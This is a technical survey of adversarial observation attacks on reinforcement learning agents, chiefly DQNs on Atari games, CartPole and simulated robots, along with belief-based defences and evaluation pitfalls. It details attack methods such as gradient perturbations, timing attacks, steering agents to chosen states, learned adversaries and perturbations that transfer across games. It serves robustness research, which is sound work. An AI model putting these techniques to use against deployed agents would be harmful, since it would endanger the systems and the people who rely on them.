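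These results show that a network can choose good and stable actions at a radius of 1/255, but not how often the truly best action changes, because the true Q-values for these games are unknown and a change that reduces the return only slightly would hardly affect the score.

An experiment by Sun and Zheng gives more direct evidence that altered Atari images keep the information an agent needs. A vanilla DQN attacked on Pong at a radius of 15/255 lost every point. When they first cleaned each altered frame with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, the average score rose to 18.8 out of 21. Sun and Zheng explain that small changes spread across the pixels nearly always produce an image the game could never display. Turning one real position into another usually requires changing a few pixels by more than a small radius allows.

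### Are the exceptions rare?

Li and colleagues prove that any exception to their assumption lies within ε of either a state where two actions tie for best or a state where the Q-values jump and the best action changes. They estimate the volume of these exceptions at around ε^d, where d is the number of inputs. For an image with thousands of pixels, this volume is practically zero.

Their proof gives that figure only when the Q-values are continuous and the number of tied states is finite, so that the ties are isolated points. But if one action is best in one region and another is best in the neighboring region, the ties usually form the boundary between them. The states within ε of that boundary can have a volume proportional to ε, which is far larger than ε^d.

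Suppose every input lies between 0 and 1, and the best action changes where one particular input crosses 0.5. The states within ε of this boundary fill a fraction 2ε of the space, however many other inputs there are. At ε = 1/255 that is about 0.8%.

The fraction can be much larger if the boundary depends on many inputs. Suppose the best action changes where the average of 7,056 inputs crosses 0.5. An attacker can move the average by ε, or about 0.0039, by shifting every input by ε in the same direction. If the inputs are uniformly random, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.0034, so in about 75% of the space it is close enough to 0.5 for the attacker to push it across.

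These figures show that a large number of inputs does not make exceptions negligible. They do not estimate how often exceptions occur in Atari, because real game screens are very different from random pixels. Even with a correct volume, we could infer little about how often an agent meets an exception, because the agent visits only a tiny part of the space of possible images.

Ties between actions are also common in some games. In Pong, the action gap can be zero while the ball is far away, although Li and colleagues treat the set of tied states as nearly empty in complex tasks. Such ties do little harm because the tied actions are equally good. The harmful states are those that have one clearly best action but lie close to states that need a different one.

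Perturbations that change what a state means are easier to find when the input is a position or a sensor reading, because a slightly wrong reading still looks normal. Sun and Zheng tested agents on a continuous grid where the agent must find gold and avoid a bomb. An agent trained with Zhang and colleagues' method, which aims to keep actions stable, averaged −100 under PGD at a radius of 0.5. Sun and Zheng suspect that the perturbations often changed what the state meant, so keeping the action stable was the wrong response. But this agent was unreliable even without an attacker, so their explanation may not account for the whole failure.

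### Acting on every state that could be true

If one observation could come from several states, the agent can consider all of them. Sun and Zheng's *belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning* keeps a set of possible true states, called the *belief*, and updates it like this:

1. When an observation arrives, the agent discards every state that could not have produced it within the radius ε.
2. For each action, it looks up the Q-value in every remaining state and keeps the lowest.
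3. It takes the action whose lowest value is highest.
4. It replaces each remaining state with the states that the chosen action could lead to, and waits for the next observation.

In symbols, the agent chooses the action a that maximises the minimum of Q(m, a) over all states m in the belief. Suppose two states remain, A and B:

| Action | Q-value in A | Q-value in B | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
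| Left | 8 | −10 | −10 |
| Right | 5 | 4 | 4 |

If the observation shows A, a greedy agent goes left. The cautious agent goes right, which is worse than going left by 3 if the true state is A and better by 14 if it is B. Venkatesh and colleagues explain that the rule uses the lowest value rather than the average because the attacker can choose the bad case, so averaging it with harmless ones would understate the danger.

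An exactly computed belief always contains the true state if the agent knows ε and how actions change the state. But guarding against the worst state in that belief can make the agent too cautious. The true state and the worst candidate can lie on opposite sides of the observation, each up to ε away, so the agent may be guarding against a state as much as 2ε from the true one.

The full method applies the same reasoning during training. Its Bellman target replaces the highest Q-value of the true next state with the best worst-case value over the possible next states. Sun and Zheng note that this update may not converge. They prove that when rewards and transitions vary smoothly, the loss from caution is bounded by an amount proportional to ε.

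On the continuous grid, Sun and Zheng estimated the belief with a neural network because calculating it exactly is impractical for large problems. Under PGD at a radius of 0.5, their agent averaged 176. An agent that used the cautious rule without any history averaged −71, and a vanilla DQN given a single estimate of the true state averaged 45.7. Each average covers only ten episodes, and the two partial versions' results varied widely, but the differences suggest that caution works much better when history has narrowed the possible true states.

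### An attack on an agent without a neural network

Sun and Zheng used worst-case reasoning both in training and at test time, so their results do not show which of the two protects the agent. Venkatesh and colleagues later separated them. Their simplest agent stores its Q-values in a table and moves on a 5 by 5 grid. The reward is -1 for each step, +10 for the gold and -10 for a bomb, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. The attacker can report the agent's true cell or any cell next to it.

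Venkatesh and colleagues trained a table with ordinary Q-learning for 2,000 episodes, then made two copies and trained each for 500 more episodes under attack. One copy used the full pessimistic method. The other, called PB-GT, also chose its training actions cautiously but learned from the ordinary Bellman target. They then tested both copies with the greedy rule and with the cautious rule, and repeated the procedure with 500 random seeds.

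The attackers were DQNs trained to minimise the agent's return. A *matched* attacker is one trained against the same decision rule it is tested on. For the cautious rule, the matched attackers could also see the agent's belief. The worst-case column below takes, for each seed, the lowest return across 21 attackers and the case with no attack:

| Q-values | Rule at test time | Clean return | Matched attackers | Worst case |
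|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Greedy | 7.35 | −612.41 | −968.88 |
| Pessimistic | Greedy | −15.14 | −690.23 | −975.80 |
| Pessimistic | Cautious | −687.34 | −435.30 | −744.33 |
| PB-GT | Greedy | 7.45 | −563.93 | −950.40 |
| PB-GT | Cautious | −732.38 | −610.51 | −848.28 |

Ordinary Q-learning's score fell from 7.35 to −612.41 under attack. The penalty for hitting the bomb is only 10, so most of this loss must come from the attacker keeping the agent wandering for hundreds of steps. The table was learned from experience, so some of its entries may be inaccurate. But it doesn't take pixels as input or have gradients to exploit, and every false observation is a real cell of the grid.

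In the worst case, the cautious rule beat the greedy rule on 89.6% of seeds with the pessimistic Q-values, raising the average by about 231, and on 76.4% with the PB-GT values, raising it by about 102. When both agents acted cautiously, the pessimistic Bellman target added about 104. Venkatesh and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from the rule used at test time. In the matched results, however, the cautious rule did slightly worse than the greedy one with the PB-GT values, though it faced attackers with more information. Training under attack was not enough by itself, since the greedy PB-GT agent did only a little better than ordinary Q-learning.

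With no attack, the cautious agent's return was −687.34, which is lower than the ordinary agent's return under matched attack. In a closer look at 50 seeds, the cautious agent had three or four possible cells to consider at a typical step, even with true observations. Some of these cells were often next to the bomb, and the agent avoided the risk by wandering until the step limit in 69.7% of episodes. The pessimistic Q-values were not the main cause of the low return, because the greedy rule still earned 7.09 using them in the median run. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that an error of one cell is large for such a small grid, but they did not test a larger one.

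The cautious agent scored better under its matched attackers than with no attacker. Those attackers would have done more damage by reporting the truth at every step, so they had not found the strongest attack, and the return of −435.30 overstates the agent's worst-case performance. Attackers that could not see the belief did even less damage, leaving an average return of −158.93. Sun and Zheng had left open how to build an attacker that exploits the belief, and these results show that testing without one can make the defence look much stronger than it is.

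### Why PGD can miss the danger

Venkatesh and colleagues also built a continuous version of the grid, with a small neural network that reads two coordinates. Each move covers 0.5 units and the attacker can shift each coordinate by up to 0.25. They trained ten agents of each kind:

| Agent | Clean return | PGD | Matched search | Matched trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, greedy | 4.08 | 4.06 | −20.75 | −18.12 |
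| PB-GT, greedy | 4.60 | 4.06 | −16.12 | −14.06 |
| Pessimistic, cautious with history | 3.67 | 4.02 | 1.98 | 1.34 |
| Pessimistic, cautious without history | −0.55 | −2.86 | −26.02 | −28.22 |

PGD hardly affected the ordinary agent, so a test that used only PGD would have made the agent look safe. PGD altered observations to lower the Q-value of the best action, and this changed the greedy action in 28% of the states visited. But a changed action does little harm if it also leads to the gold. The matched search tested 32 false observations at each step and used the one that made the agent take the action with the lowest Q-value at its true position. This search selected observations by the consequences of the resulting action, and it did far more damage than PGD.

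The cautious agent with history withstood both matched attackers and lost little when there was no attack. Swapping the decision rules on five of the seeds again suggested that the protection came from the decision rule. With the PB-GT network, for example, changing the rule from greedy to cautious raised the return under matched search from −17.01 to 1.86. The pessimistic Bellman target gave no measurable benefit here.

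In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and can score up to 500. Venkatesh and colleagues allowed errors of up to 0.05 in each of the agent's four readings and trained five agents of each kind. Vanilla DQNs scored 500 without interference, 290.9 with random noise and 300.1 when an attacker picked the worst of 32 random perturbations. Applying the cautious rule to the same networks, with no further training, raised both lower scores to 500. This is the clearest evidence that the rule itself can protect an agent.

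The protection has limits. In a smaller test on two of these networks, the attacker added a constant error to the readings of the pole's angle and speed. The worst error cut the cautious agent's score to 139.9 at a radius of 0.10 and to 9.1 at a radius of 0.15. The belief in these experiments also came from the true equations of motion, which a real system may not have. When Venkatesh and colleagues tried a learned belief on CartPole instead, the cautious agent averaged only 132.1 even without an attacker.

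Checking many possible states also takes time. Each decision took about 2.3 times as long on the continuous grid and 34 times as long on CartPole, though a CartPole decision still took only 1.14 milliseconds. Venkatesh and colleagues propose using the cautious rule only when many states remain possible or the best action has a small lead, and the greedy rule otherwise. They have not yet tested this combination and did not run their agents on Atari.

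## How wrong actions add up over an episode

A test-time attack lowers an agent's reward only by changing its actions, so *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) treats an attack on observations as a change of policy. If the attacker always replaces the observation of one state with that of another, the agent acts in the first state as it would normally act in the second. It gets the same return as an unattacked agent with a worse policy, and the loss from the attack is the difference in return between the original policy and the worse one.

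### Adding up the losses

Suppose the agent's Q-values are exact, and let V(s) be the highest Q-value in state s. If an attack makes the agent take action b there, the agent loses

ℓ = V(s) − Q(s, b)

If b is the second-best action, this loss is the action gap. Q(s, b) is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so at the first step

V(s₀) = ℓ₀ + E[ r₀ + γ · V(s₁) ]

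The same equation holds at s₁ and at every later state. Substituting for V(s₁), then for V(s₂) and so on, leaves two sums. One is the discounted return under attack, and the other is the discounted total of the losses:

return without attack − return under attack = E[ ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + γ²ℓ₂ + … ]

This is the *performance difference identity*. It also holds for an imperfect agent, as long as V and Q are the true values of continuing with that agent's own policy. Some losses may then be negative, because a false observation can accidentally lead to a better action.

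If γ is 0.99 and the agent loses 0.05 at every step, the total loss is 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5. The first 100 steps account for about 3.2 of this. The total is smaller if the episode is short or the attacker changes only some of the actions. It also cannot exceed the difference between the best and worst returns the task allows, so further wrong actions do no harm once the agent has lost all the return it could lose.

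The size of the loss from a wrong action depends greatly on whether the agent can recover. In the earlier Pong example, a wrong move while the ball was far away lowered the value from 0.70 to 0.686, a loss of 0.014. If the agent moves the wrong way just as the ball arrives, the value can fall from about 0.7 to −0.9, a loss of about 1.6. That is more than the total from an endless series of 0.014 losses, which add up to only 1.4 after discounting.

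Small errors can still lead to a large one, as when repeated wrong moves leave the paddle too far from the ball to reach it. The identity accounts for this by measuring each loss in the state the agent reaches under attack.

### From any wrong action to the worst one

Huang and colleagues' attacker needs the gradient of the victim's network or of a substitute. The attack only makes the agent's preferred action less likely, so the agent may take another action that is just as good.

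In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017) instead aimed for the action with the lowest Q-value. Their white-box attacker passes the Q-values through a softmax and finds the direction of input change that raises that action's probability fastest. It then tries several random step lengths in this direction and uses the one that leads the agent to the worst action among those tried, judged by Q-values for the true observation.

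They tested the attack on Double DQNs in CartPole and in Mountain Car, where a weak car has to climb a hill. It reduced returns more than Huang and colleagues' method did. So did a cruder attack that sampled random noise and kept whichever sample led to the lowest-valued action. Checking how bad the resulting action was apparently helped more than following a gradient. But CartPole has only four inputs and Mountain Car has two. Random search should work much less well on Atari images, where the effects of random changes to thousands of pixels mostly cancel out.

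When the radius is small, an attacker aiming for the worst action may be unable to raise that action's Q-value above all the others. The agent may then keep its original action, even though a push towards the second-best action would have succeeded. The attack also depends on the network's Q-value estimates, so it can pick the wrong target if those are inaccurate.

### Attacking only at critical moments

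An attacker who alters fewer observations is harder to detect. In *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, Kos and Song (2017) looked for the moments in Pong when altering an observation matters. They attacked an A3C agent, which learns a policy directly and also estimates the value of each state. The attacker used FGSM with a radius of 0.001 and needed the policy's gradient and the value estimate.

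Kos and Song found that attacking every tenth frame, or about 125 times an episode, did little harm. Attacking only when the estimated value was above 1.4 did much more damage, with about 120 attacks an episode. In another test, they computed a new perturbation every tenth frame and reused it on the frames in between. This was as effective as computing a new one for every frame and took less computation.

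A high value is an imperfect sign of a critical moment. It predicts that the agent will score soon, but the agent's next action may not matter. For example, if the ball has already passed the opponent, the value is high but every action is equally good.

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used a more direct signal. For a DQN, their white-box attacker turns the Q-values into softmax probabilities and subtracts the lowest from the highest. The attacker acts only when this difference exceeds a threshold, and pushes the agent towards its lowest-ranked action. With two actions whose Q-values are 0.70 and 0.686, the difference is 0.007. With Q-values of 0.7 and −0.9 it is 0.66, so a threshold between these differences would separate the moment when a wrong action is harmless from the one when it is harmful.

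Lin and colleagues attacked DQN and A3C agents on five Atari games, changing pixels by about 0.007 on a scale of 0 to 1, or slightly less than two of 256 shades. On average, attacking 25% of the steps reduced the return as much as attacking all of them. In one Pong episode, a perturbation at step 84 changed the agent's action from "up" to "down" and it missed the ball, but a perturbation at step 25 did not affect the reward. DQN was more vulnerable than A3C in most of the games, though not in Pong.

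The threshold is a shortcut, since an episode of L steps has 2^L possible sets of steps to attack, far too many to test. Lin and colleagues' rule is applied to each step separately, so it would miss an early mistake that loses little reward itself but makes a later mistake lose more.

### Steering the agent towards a chosen goal

Some attackers want a particular outcome and do not care about the score as such. Lin and colleagues also designed an *enchanting attack*, which leads the agent to a chosen state. Besides access to the agent's network, the attacker needs a second network that predicts future frames of the game from a sequence of actions. At each step, the attacker:

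1. samples 2,000 sequences of actions and predicts where each would lead;
2. keeps the 400 that end closest to the target, samples new sequences resembling them, and repeats this several times;
3. alters the observation so that the agent takes the first action of the best sequence, then plans again from the new state.

In three of the five games, the agent reached the target more than 70% of the time when the target was less than 40 steps away. The attack did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the predictions were less accurate.

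Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018), in *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, let the attacker specify a reward instead of a state. They placed a second network in front of a trained DQN to add a perturbation to every observation. They then trained the combined network as a single DQN on the attacker's reward, keeping the victim's weights fixed. The attacker needs white-box access to the victim and an environment for this training, but afterwards only has to run the perturbation network.

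In Tretschk and colleagues' Pong experiment, the attacker received a reward each time the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's edge of the screen. Eight ordinary agents hit this area about 100 times in 40,000 frames. Under attack, they hit it about as often as DQNs trained from scratch to do so. The researchers limited the overall size of the perturbation rather than the change to each pixel. If spread evenly, the perturbation could change each pixel by about four shades, which they judged visible but too small to hinder a human player.

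Tretschk and colleagues compared their perturbation network with a simpler attack, in which a separate DQN trained for the attacker's goal chose an action and FGSM pushed the victim towards it. The five victims they trained themselves took the chosen action 86% to 95% of the time. Three agents that OpenAI had trained for longer took it only 49% to 61% of the time, and against these the perturbation network gained the attacker more reward than FGSM did. The researchers suspect that longer training and a different exploration schedule made the OpenAI agents more resistant to FGSM.

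### Learning the attack from its results

An attacker can also learn by trial and error which perturbations reduce the return. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* describes how to train a neural network to do this. The network takes the true state as input and outputs a perturbation, which is clipped to the allowed radius. Its reward is the victim's reward with the sign reversed. The attacker doesn't need the victim's weights or gradients, but must be able to run the victim many times and see its rewards.

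The victims in this study were simulated robots trained with PPO, which learns a policy directly, so they were not DQNs. Each figure is an average over 50 episodes, with the attacker active at every step:

| Robot | Clean return | Random noise | Largest change in action | Best earlier attack | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 |
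| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 |

The best earlier attack made Ant and HalfCheetah stop moving. The learned attack made them run the wrong way, which earns a negative return.

This approach is difficult to apply to images because the attacker has to learn how to change every pixel. Sun and colleagues split the attacker into two parts. A *director* uses reinforcement learning to learn how the victim's choice of action should change, and an *actor* uses the victim's gradients to find the pixel changes that push the choice as far as possible in that direction. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so the director's task is far smaller than choosing thousands of pixel values. But the attacker needs white-box access to compute the gradients.

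Sun and colleagues prove that the best possible director produces the strongest attack within the radius. In their experiments on Atari games and simulated robots, the method did more damage than earlier attacks. The proof does not guarantee that training will find the best director, and in later tests by other researchers the method was sometimes weaker than much simpler attacks.

### Why the largest disturbance may not do the most damage

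The Q-value of a wrong action assumes that the agent acts freely afterwards. An attacker who plans to interfere again can therefore do more harm with an action that looks nearly harmless. Suppose an agent reaches a junction with three choices:

| Action | Q-value | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 10 | The agent reaches its goal |
| Left | 4 | The episode ends with a small prize |
| Right | 9 | The agent comes to a cliff edge but can still turn back |

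An attacker who considers only the current step sends the agent left, where it loses 6 and the episode ends. An attacker who plans ahead sends it right, where it loses only 1. If a second false observation then makes the agent step off the cliff and lose another 50, the total discounted loss is 1 + 0.99 × 50, or 50.5.

An attacker who maximises the change in the agent's action probabilities may do worse still, because that change says nothing about cost.

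Recent experiments show the difference clearly in agents with a *world model*, a network that learns to predict how the environment changes. The agent uses it to maintain an internal summary of what it has seen, and chooses actions based on that summary. These agents are not deep Q-networks, so the experiments are more useful for comparing attacks than for judging how fragile a DQN is.

*CIVA* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attacks one such agent, DreamerV3, at a radius of 24/255. The white-box attacker first collects 600 perturbations that lower the agent's estimate of its future return, and extracts 32 pixel patterns from them. During the episode, the attacker adjusts only the mixture of these patterns, gradually from frame to frame. Wang and colleagues argue that the agent's memory dilutes perturbations that change abruptly.

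On a walking task, Wang and colleagues' attack, which targets long-term reward, reduced the return by 26%. Sun and colleagues' method reduced it by only 17%, even though it changed the action probabilities more, with a score of 1.35 against 1.13 on a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. Wang and colleagues also tried a version of their attack that targeted the agent's prediction of its immediate reward. This version changed the action probabilities almost as much as the original, scoring 1.05, but reduced the return by less than 5%. The two versions differed only in their target, so this is good evidence that the target affects how much an attack reduces the return.

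On Pong, the attack lowered the score from 21 to 3. It also changed the action probabilities more than any rival attack, so the attack that changes them most can also do the most damage. Sun and colleagues' method lowered the score only to 17, while an attack designed only to cause a large immediate change in action lowered it to 7. Each score is an average over five episodes.

A radius of 24/255 is 24 times as large as the one at which Li and colleagues' vanilla DQNs lost every point in Pong. World-model agents may be harder to disrupt, but the two studies used different attacks, image sizes and training methods, so it is unclear from this comparison whether the world model explains the difference in robustness.

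### Why weak attackers make agents look robust

An agent's return under one attack is only an upper limit on its worst-case return, since another attack may do more damage. Venkatesh and colleagues' grid experiments with matched attackers gave one example. Another comes from a version of the Ant robot trained to keep its actions stable. Its return was 4,292 without an attack, 4,662 under the attack that seeks the largest change in action, and 4,805 under an attack based on Pattanaik and colleagues' method. The learned attack cut its return to 2,511, a weakness that the other two attacks would not have revealed.

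An attack's effect depends on its settings as well as its type. *WMAttack* (2026) uses a language model to search for effective combinations of attack method, radius, number of steps and restarts. The search starts from settings that worked on similar tasks and uses the results of earlier trials to choose new ones. Guo, Fu and colleagues tested it on DreamerV3 agents in 26 Atari games and 20 control tasks.

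On the control tasks, random search changed the agent's action 72% of the time and produced a normalised loss of return of 0.35. Guo and colleagues' guided search changed the action only slightly more often, 80% of the time, but nearly doubled the loss to 0.68. Their search also took about twice as long per evaluation and could choose a larger radius, so better targeting may not explain the whole increase. The most effective attack method differed between Atari and the control tasks, which is a reason to test with several methods.

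The 2026 benchmark library RoAd-RL makes it easier to run the same tests on different agents, but its attacks on DQNs are still fairly weak. Mohan and colleagues evaluated 192 combinations of agent, attack and defence, using 600 episodes for each. The library has three attacks: FGSM, PGD and JSMA, which changes only the most influential inputs. All three use gradients to attack the current decision, without choosing when to attack or learning from the resulting returns. The undefended DQN's high scores on the driving task are therefore little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker that plans ahead.

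Scores in the benchmark can also mislead. A PPO agent on the driving task kept exactly 100% of its clean return under every attack and with every defence. It may have acted the same way whatever it observed, which would make it immune to false observations but not necessarily a good driver. On LunarLander, a poorly trained PPO agent scored higher under attack than without it. Some defences did more harm than the attacks. The LunarLander DQN kept most of its clean return under FGSM with no defence, but scored below zero when a detector replaced observations it flagged as suspicious.

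Attacks can also be too strong to be useful, particularly for training an agent. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a narrow bridge. In open ground, the agent can still recover when an attacker hides almost everything from it. The same attack on the bridge makes crossing nearly impossible, and if there is no other route, the agent has nothing to learn from the failure.

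They solve this by setting the strength of the attack separately for each state. An agent that has adapted to the attack must still be able to achieve at least its worst-case value plus a chosen share of the difference between that value and its value without an attack. If the two values are −10 and 10 and the share is 60%, the agent must be able to achieve at least 2. The attack is therefore weaker in states where a mistake would be irreversible.

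Schott and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah with an agent trained by SAC. SAC is a method for continuous actions, so the result may not carry over to DQNs. Agents trained against attacks of one fixed size performed well against that size but less well against others. Training with a share of 60% gave higher returns than training with random attack sizes, whether or not the agent was under attack.

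## Weaknesses shared across games and networks, and failures under ordinary image changes

An attacker can often mislead a DQN without knowing its weights, because a perturbation computed on one network tends to work on others. For this to happen, the networks' gradients need to agree only slightly more often than chance.

Suppose an attacker runs FGSM on a substitute network, and every input affects the target's Q-value gap equally strongly. Changing an input helps the attacker if its gradient has the same sign in both networks, and works against the attacker otherwise. If the signs agree on 55% of the inputs, the attack has 55% − 45% = 10% of a white-box attack's effect. Random noise spread over 28,224 inputs typically has only about 0.6%. The attacker can make up much of the shortfall from the white-box attack with a larger radius.

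### Transfer between networks trained on the same game

Researchers measure transfer by computing perturbations on a source network, adding them to a target network's observations and seeing how much harm they do. In 2017, Behzadan and Munir ran an easy version of this test, in which the target Q-network had a similar architecture to the source and was trained on the source's replay buffer. More than 70% of the perturbations computed on the source also affected the target. Because both networks learned from the same transitions, this result is only weak evidence about transfer between agents that gather their own data.

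Huang and colleagues tested agents trained separately on the same game. Perturbations transferred less well between agents trained by different methods than between agents trained by the same method, but in most games they still cut the return significantly, especially at larger radii.

When the attacker concentrated the change in a few pixels, attacks transferred between training methods were nearly as effective as attacks made with full access to the target. The false ball in Pong suggests why, since any agent that has learned to follow the ball may respond to a second one, whatever its weights are.

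### Reusing one perturbation across episodes and games

Both of these studies computed a new perturbation for each observation. Kos and Song had reused one for several frames in a row, and Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, went much further by reusing a single perturbation for an entire episode. (An MDP is a decision process, in this case a game.) The procedure was:

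1. Pick a random observation from one episode and find a small change that makes the agent choose a different action.
2. Scale this change to a fixed Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.
3. Add the same scaled change to every observation in another episode, or in an episode of another game.

The agents were Double DQNs trained on six Atari games. Korkmaz found the initial change with two methods, Carlini–Wagner and elastic-net. Carlini–Wagner looks for the change that alters the action with the smallest sum of squared pixel changes. The elastic-net method also penalises the sum of the absolute changes, which concentrates the perturbation in fewer pixels.

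As a control, Korkmaz added random noise of the same Euclidean length, chosen so that the noise had little effect. The results are given as an *impact*, where 0 means no loss and 1 means the agent did as badly as if it had taken the worst action in every state. Each figure is an average over ten episodes:

| Game under attack | Random noise | New perturbation each time, elastic-net | From another episode, elastic-net | From another game, elastic-net | From another game, Carlini–Wagner |
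|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.078 | 0.646 | 0.764 | 0.496 | 0.022 |
| RoadRunner | 0.027 | 0.821 | 0.961 | 0.816 | 0.919 |
| JamesBond | 0.038 | 0.098 | 0.612 | 0.910 | 0.304 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.054 | 0.750 | 0.980 | 0.993 | 0.036 |
| TimePilot | 0.031 | 0.815 | 0.517 | 0.312 | 0.017 |
| Pong | 0.045 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.966 |

How well a perturbation transfers between games depends heavily on how the attacker computes it. A perturbation from another game did far more harm than noise in all six games when computed with the elastic-net method, but no more harm than noise in BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot when computed with the Carlini–Wagner method.

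In JamesBond, reusing an old perturbation was much more effective than computing a new one for every observation. The reused perturbation kept pushing the agent towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles, while new perturbations pushed it towards a different action each time. In CrazyClimber, 71% of the changed choices switched to a single action, and the agent got stuck.

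Korkmaz also applied perturbations from vanilla agents to agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' defence. A perturbation from a vanilla CrazyClimber agent had an impact of 0.659 on a defended Pong agent, which Korkmaz describes as a 65.9% drop in performance. If the Pong agent would have scored 21 without the attack and −21 by always taking the worst action, the attack lowered its score by about 28 points, to roughly −7. Random noise had an impact of only 0.019. The attacker didn't need the target's weights or a network trained on the same game, but did have to alter every observation the agent received.

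### What the shared directions might be

Korkmaz argues that this happens because the agents rely on *non-robust features*, patterns that help a network make good decisions but can be created or destroyed by changes too small for a person to notice. On this view, a perturbation that pushes many different observations towards the same action probably matches a pattern the network uses to choose that action.

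The experiments give stronger evidence that shared sensitive directions exist than that this explanation for them is correct. For example, if a linear model scores each action by multiplying the pixels by a set of weights, adding those weights to the image raises that action's score in every state. Korkmaz proves that, under certain conditions, such a perturbation ruins the agent's return while random noise of the same size does not. The proof does not require this pattern of weights to appear in real game images or to predict anything useful about them.

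The random-noise control is also an imperfect comparison, because the noise affects the whole image, while an elastic-net perturbation concentrates its change in fewer pixels. An equally concentrated random pattern would have been fairer. Without one, we cannot tell how much of the harm across games came from a shared weakness and how much came from adding a strong, fixed mark to the screen.

The networks' common design is another possible cause. Korkmaz found that perturbations transferred almost completely to four versions of Double DQN on Pong, with impacts of at least 0.966 even when the perturbations came from another game. But the versions differed only in their final layers and in how training sampled the replay buffer, so their similar convolutional layers could have given all four the same weakness.

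*Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested trained attackers, which used PGD to compute their perturbations, on games they had not trained on. Nearly all of them became less effective, some by as much as 90%. This is compatible with Korkmaz's result, because a learned strategy for attacking one game may be useless in another even if both networks are sensitive to the same pixel pattern.

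### Finding a network's main sensitive direction

A perturbation computed from one random state may not represent the network's behaviour in other states. In 2024, Korkmaz introduced a method that combines information from many states. For each state, it computes the gradient of the softmax loss used in FGSM, which is the direction that most quickly weakens the agent's preference for its chosen action. It then looks for the single direction along which these gradients are largest overall.

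Averaging the gradients would not work, because opposite gradients cancel out. The method instead multiplies each gradient g by its own transpose, which gives a square matrix, and averages the matrices:

L = (g₁g₁ᵀ + g₂g₂ᵀ + … + gₙgₙᵀ) / n

The *leading eigenvector* of L is the unit vector along which the average squared slope is largest, and its eigenvalue is that average.

Suppose an image has two pixels, and the gradients in two states are (2, 1) and (−1, −2). Their average is (0.5, −0.5), which corresponds to raising one pixel and lowering the other. The matrix L has rows (2.5, 2) and (2, 2.5). Its eigenvalue is 4.5 along (1, 1) and only 0.5 along (1, −1). The network is therefore most sensitive when both pixels change in the same direction, and the average gradient points in the least sensitive direction.

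This example also shows that the main sensitive direction is not automatically a good attack. An attacker who raised both pixels in both observations would weaken the agent's preference in the first state but strengthen it in the second.

To compare two sets of episodes, Korkmaz measures how steep the loss is on the first set along the main direction found from the second, then divides by the largest possible value to get a score between 0 and 1. Two sets of unaltered episodes scored 0.99 in Freeway, 0.84 in BankHeist, 0.77 in RoadRunner and 0.49 in Pong. The main direction is quite stable in Freeway but varies considerably in Pong, even without altered images. Blurring the images lowered the scores to 0.27 in Freeway, 0.10 in BankHeist, 0.25 in RoadRunner and 0.08 in Pong, so it also changed which pixels the network was most sensitive to.

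Korkmaz then examined agents trained with Zhang and colleagues' defence. These agents' main sensitive directions were concentrated in small areas of the screen, away from those that mattered most for vanilla agents. In RoadRunner and Freeway, the agents' sensitivity also varied much more from one moment to the next. Korkmaz concludes that robust training replaces the sensitive directions instead of removing them.

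The images clearly show sensitivity moving to new areas, but this does not establish that the defended agents are equally easy to attack. Any network whose output depends on its input has a main sensitive direction, however small its gradients are. Showing that the overall danger remained would require comparing the eigenvalues with the gaps between Q-values. The plots of sensitivity over time use standardised gradients, so they show how much sensitivity fluctuates but not whether its overall level fell.

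The 2022 and 2024 results also seem to conflict, since the 2022 study found that perturbations from vanilla agents still harmed defended ones. Both can be true if a defended network is most sensitive in new places but remains somewhat sensitive in the old ones. The 2022 attacks limited the perturbation's total length rather than the change to each pixel, so some pixels may have changed by more than the defence was designed to handle.

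### Brightness, blur and rotation

An agent can also fail when nobody is trying to mislead it. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, applied ordinary image changes to every observation, without using the agent's weights. Brightness and contrast changes multiply each pixel by one number and add another. Median blur replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours. These were some of the results for vanilla Double DQNs, averaged over ten runs:

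| Change | Setting in Pong | Pong score | Setting in BankHeist | BankHeist score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast and brightness | × 1.7, + 40 shades | −21.0 | × 1.2, + 40 shades | 17 |
| Median blur | 3 × 3 pixels | −21.0 | 5 × 5 pixels | 18 |
| Rotation | 3 degrees | −20.6 | 1.4 degrees | 2 |
| Shift | 2 pixels on one axis, 1 on the other | −21.0 | 1 pixel on each axis | 13 |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | Computed from the network | −20.8 | Computed from the network | 15 |

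These changes are large by the measure used for most attacks. Adding 40 shades to a pixel is 40 times the usual radius of 1/255, and a slight rotation can turn pixels at the edge of an object from black to white. Korkmaz used a different measure, which compares how two images activate a network trained on photographs and usually matches human judgements of similarity. By this measure, a rotated Pong screen was 0.10 from the original, while one altered by the Carlini–Wagner attack was 0.61 away. Sometimes the ordinary change moved the screen further from the original than the attack did, as with blur in BankHeist.

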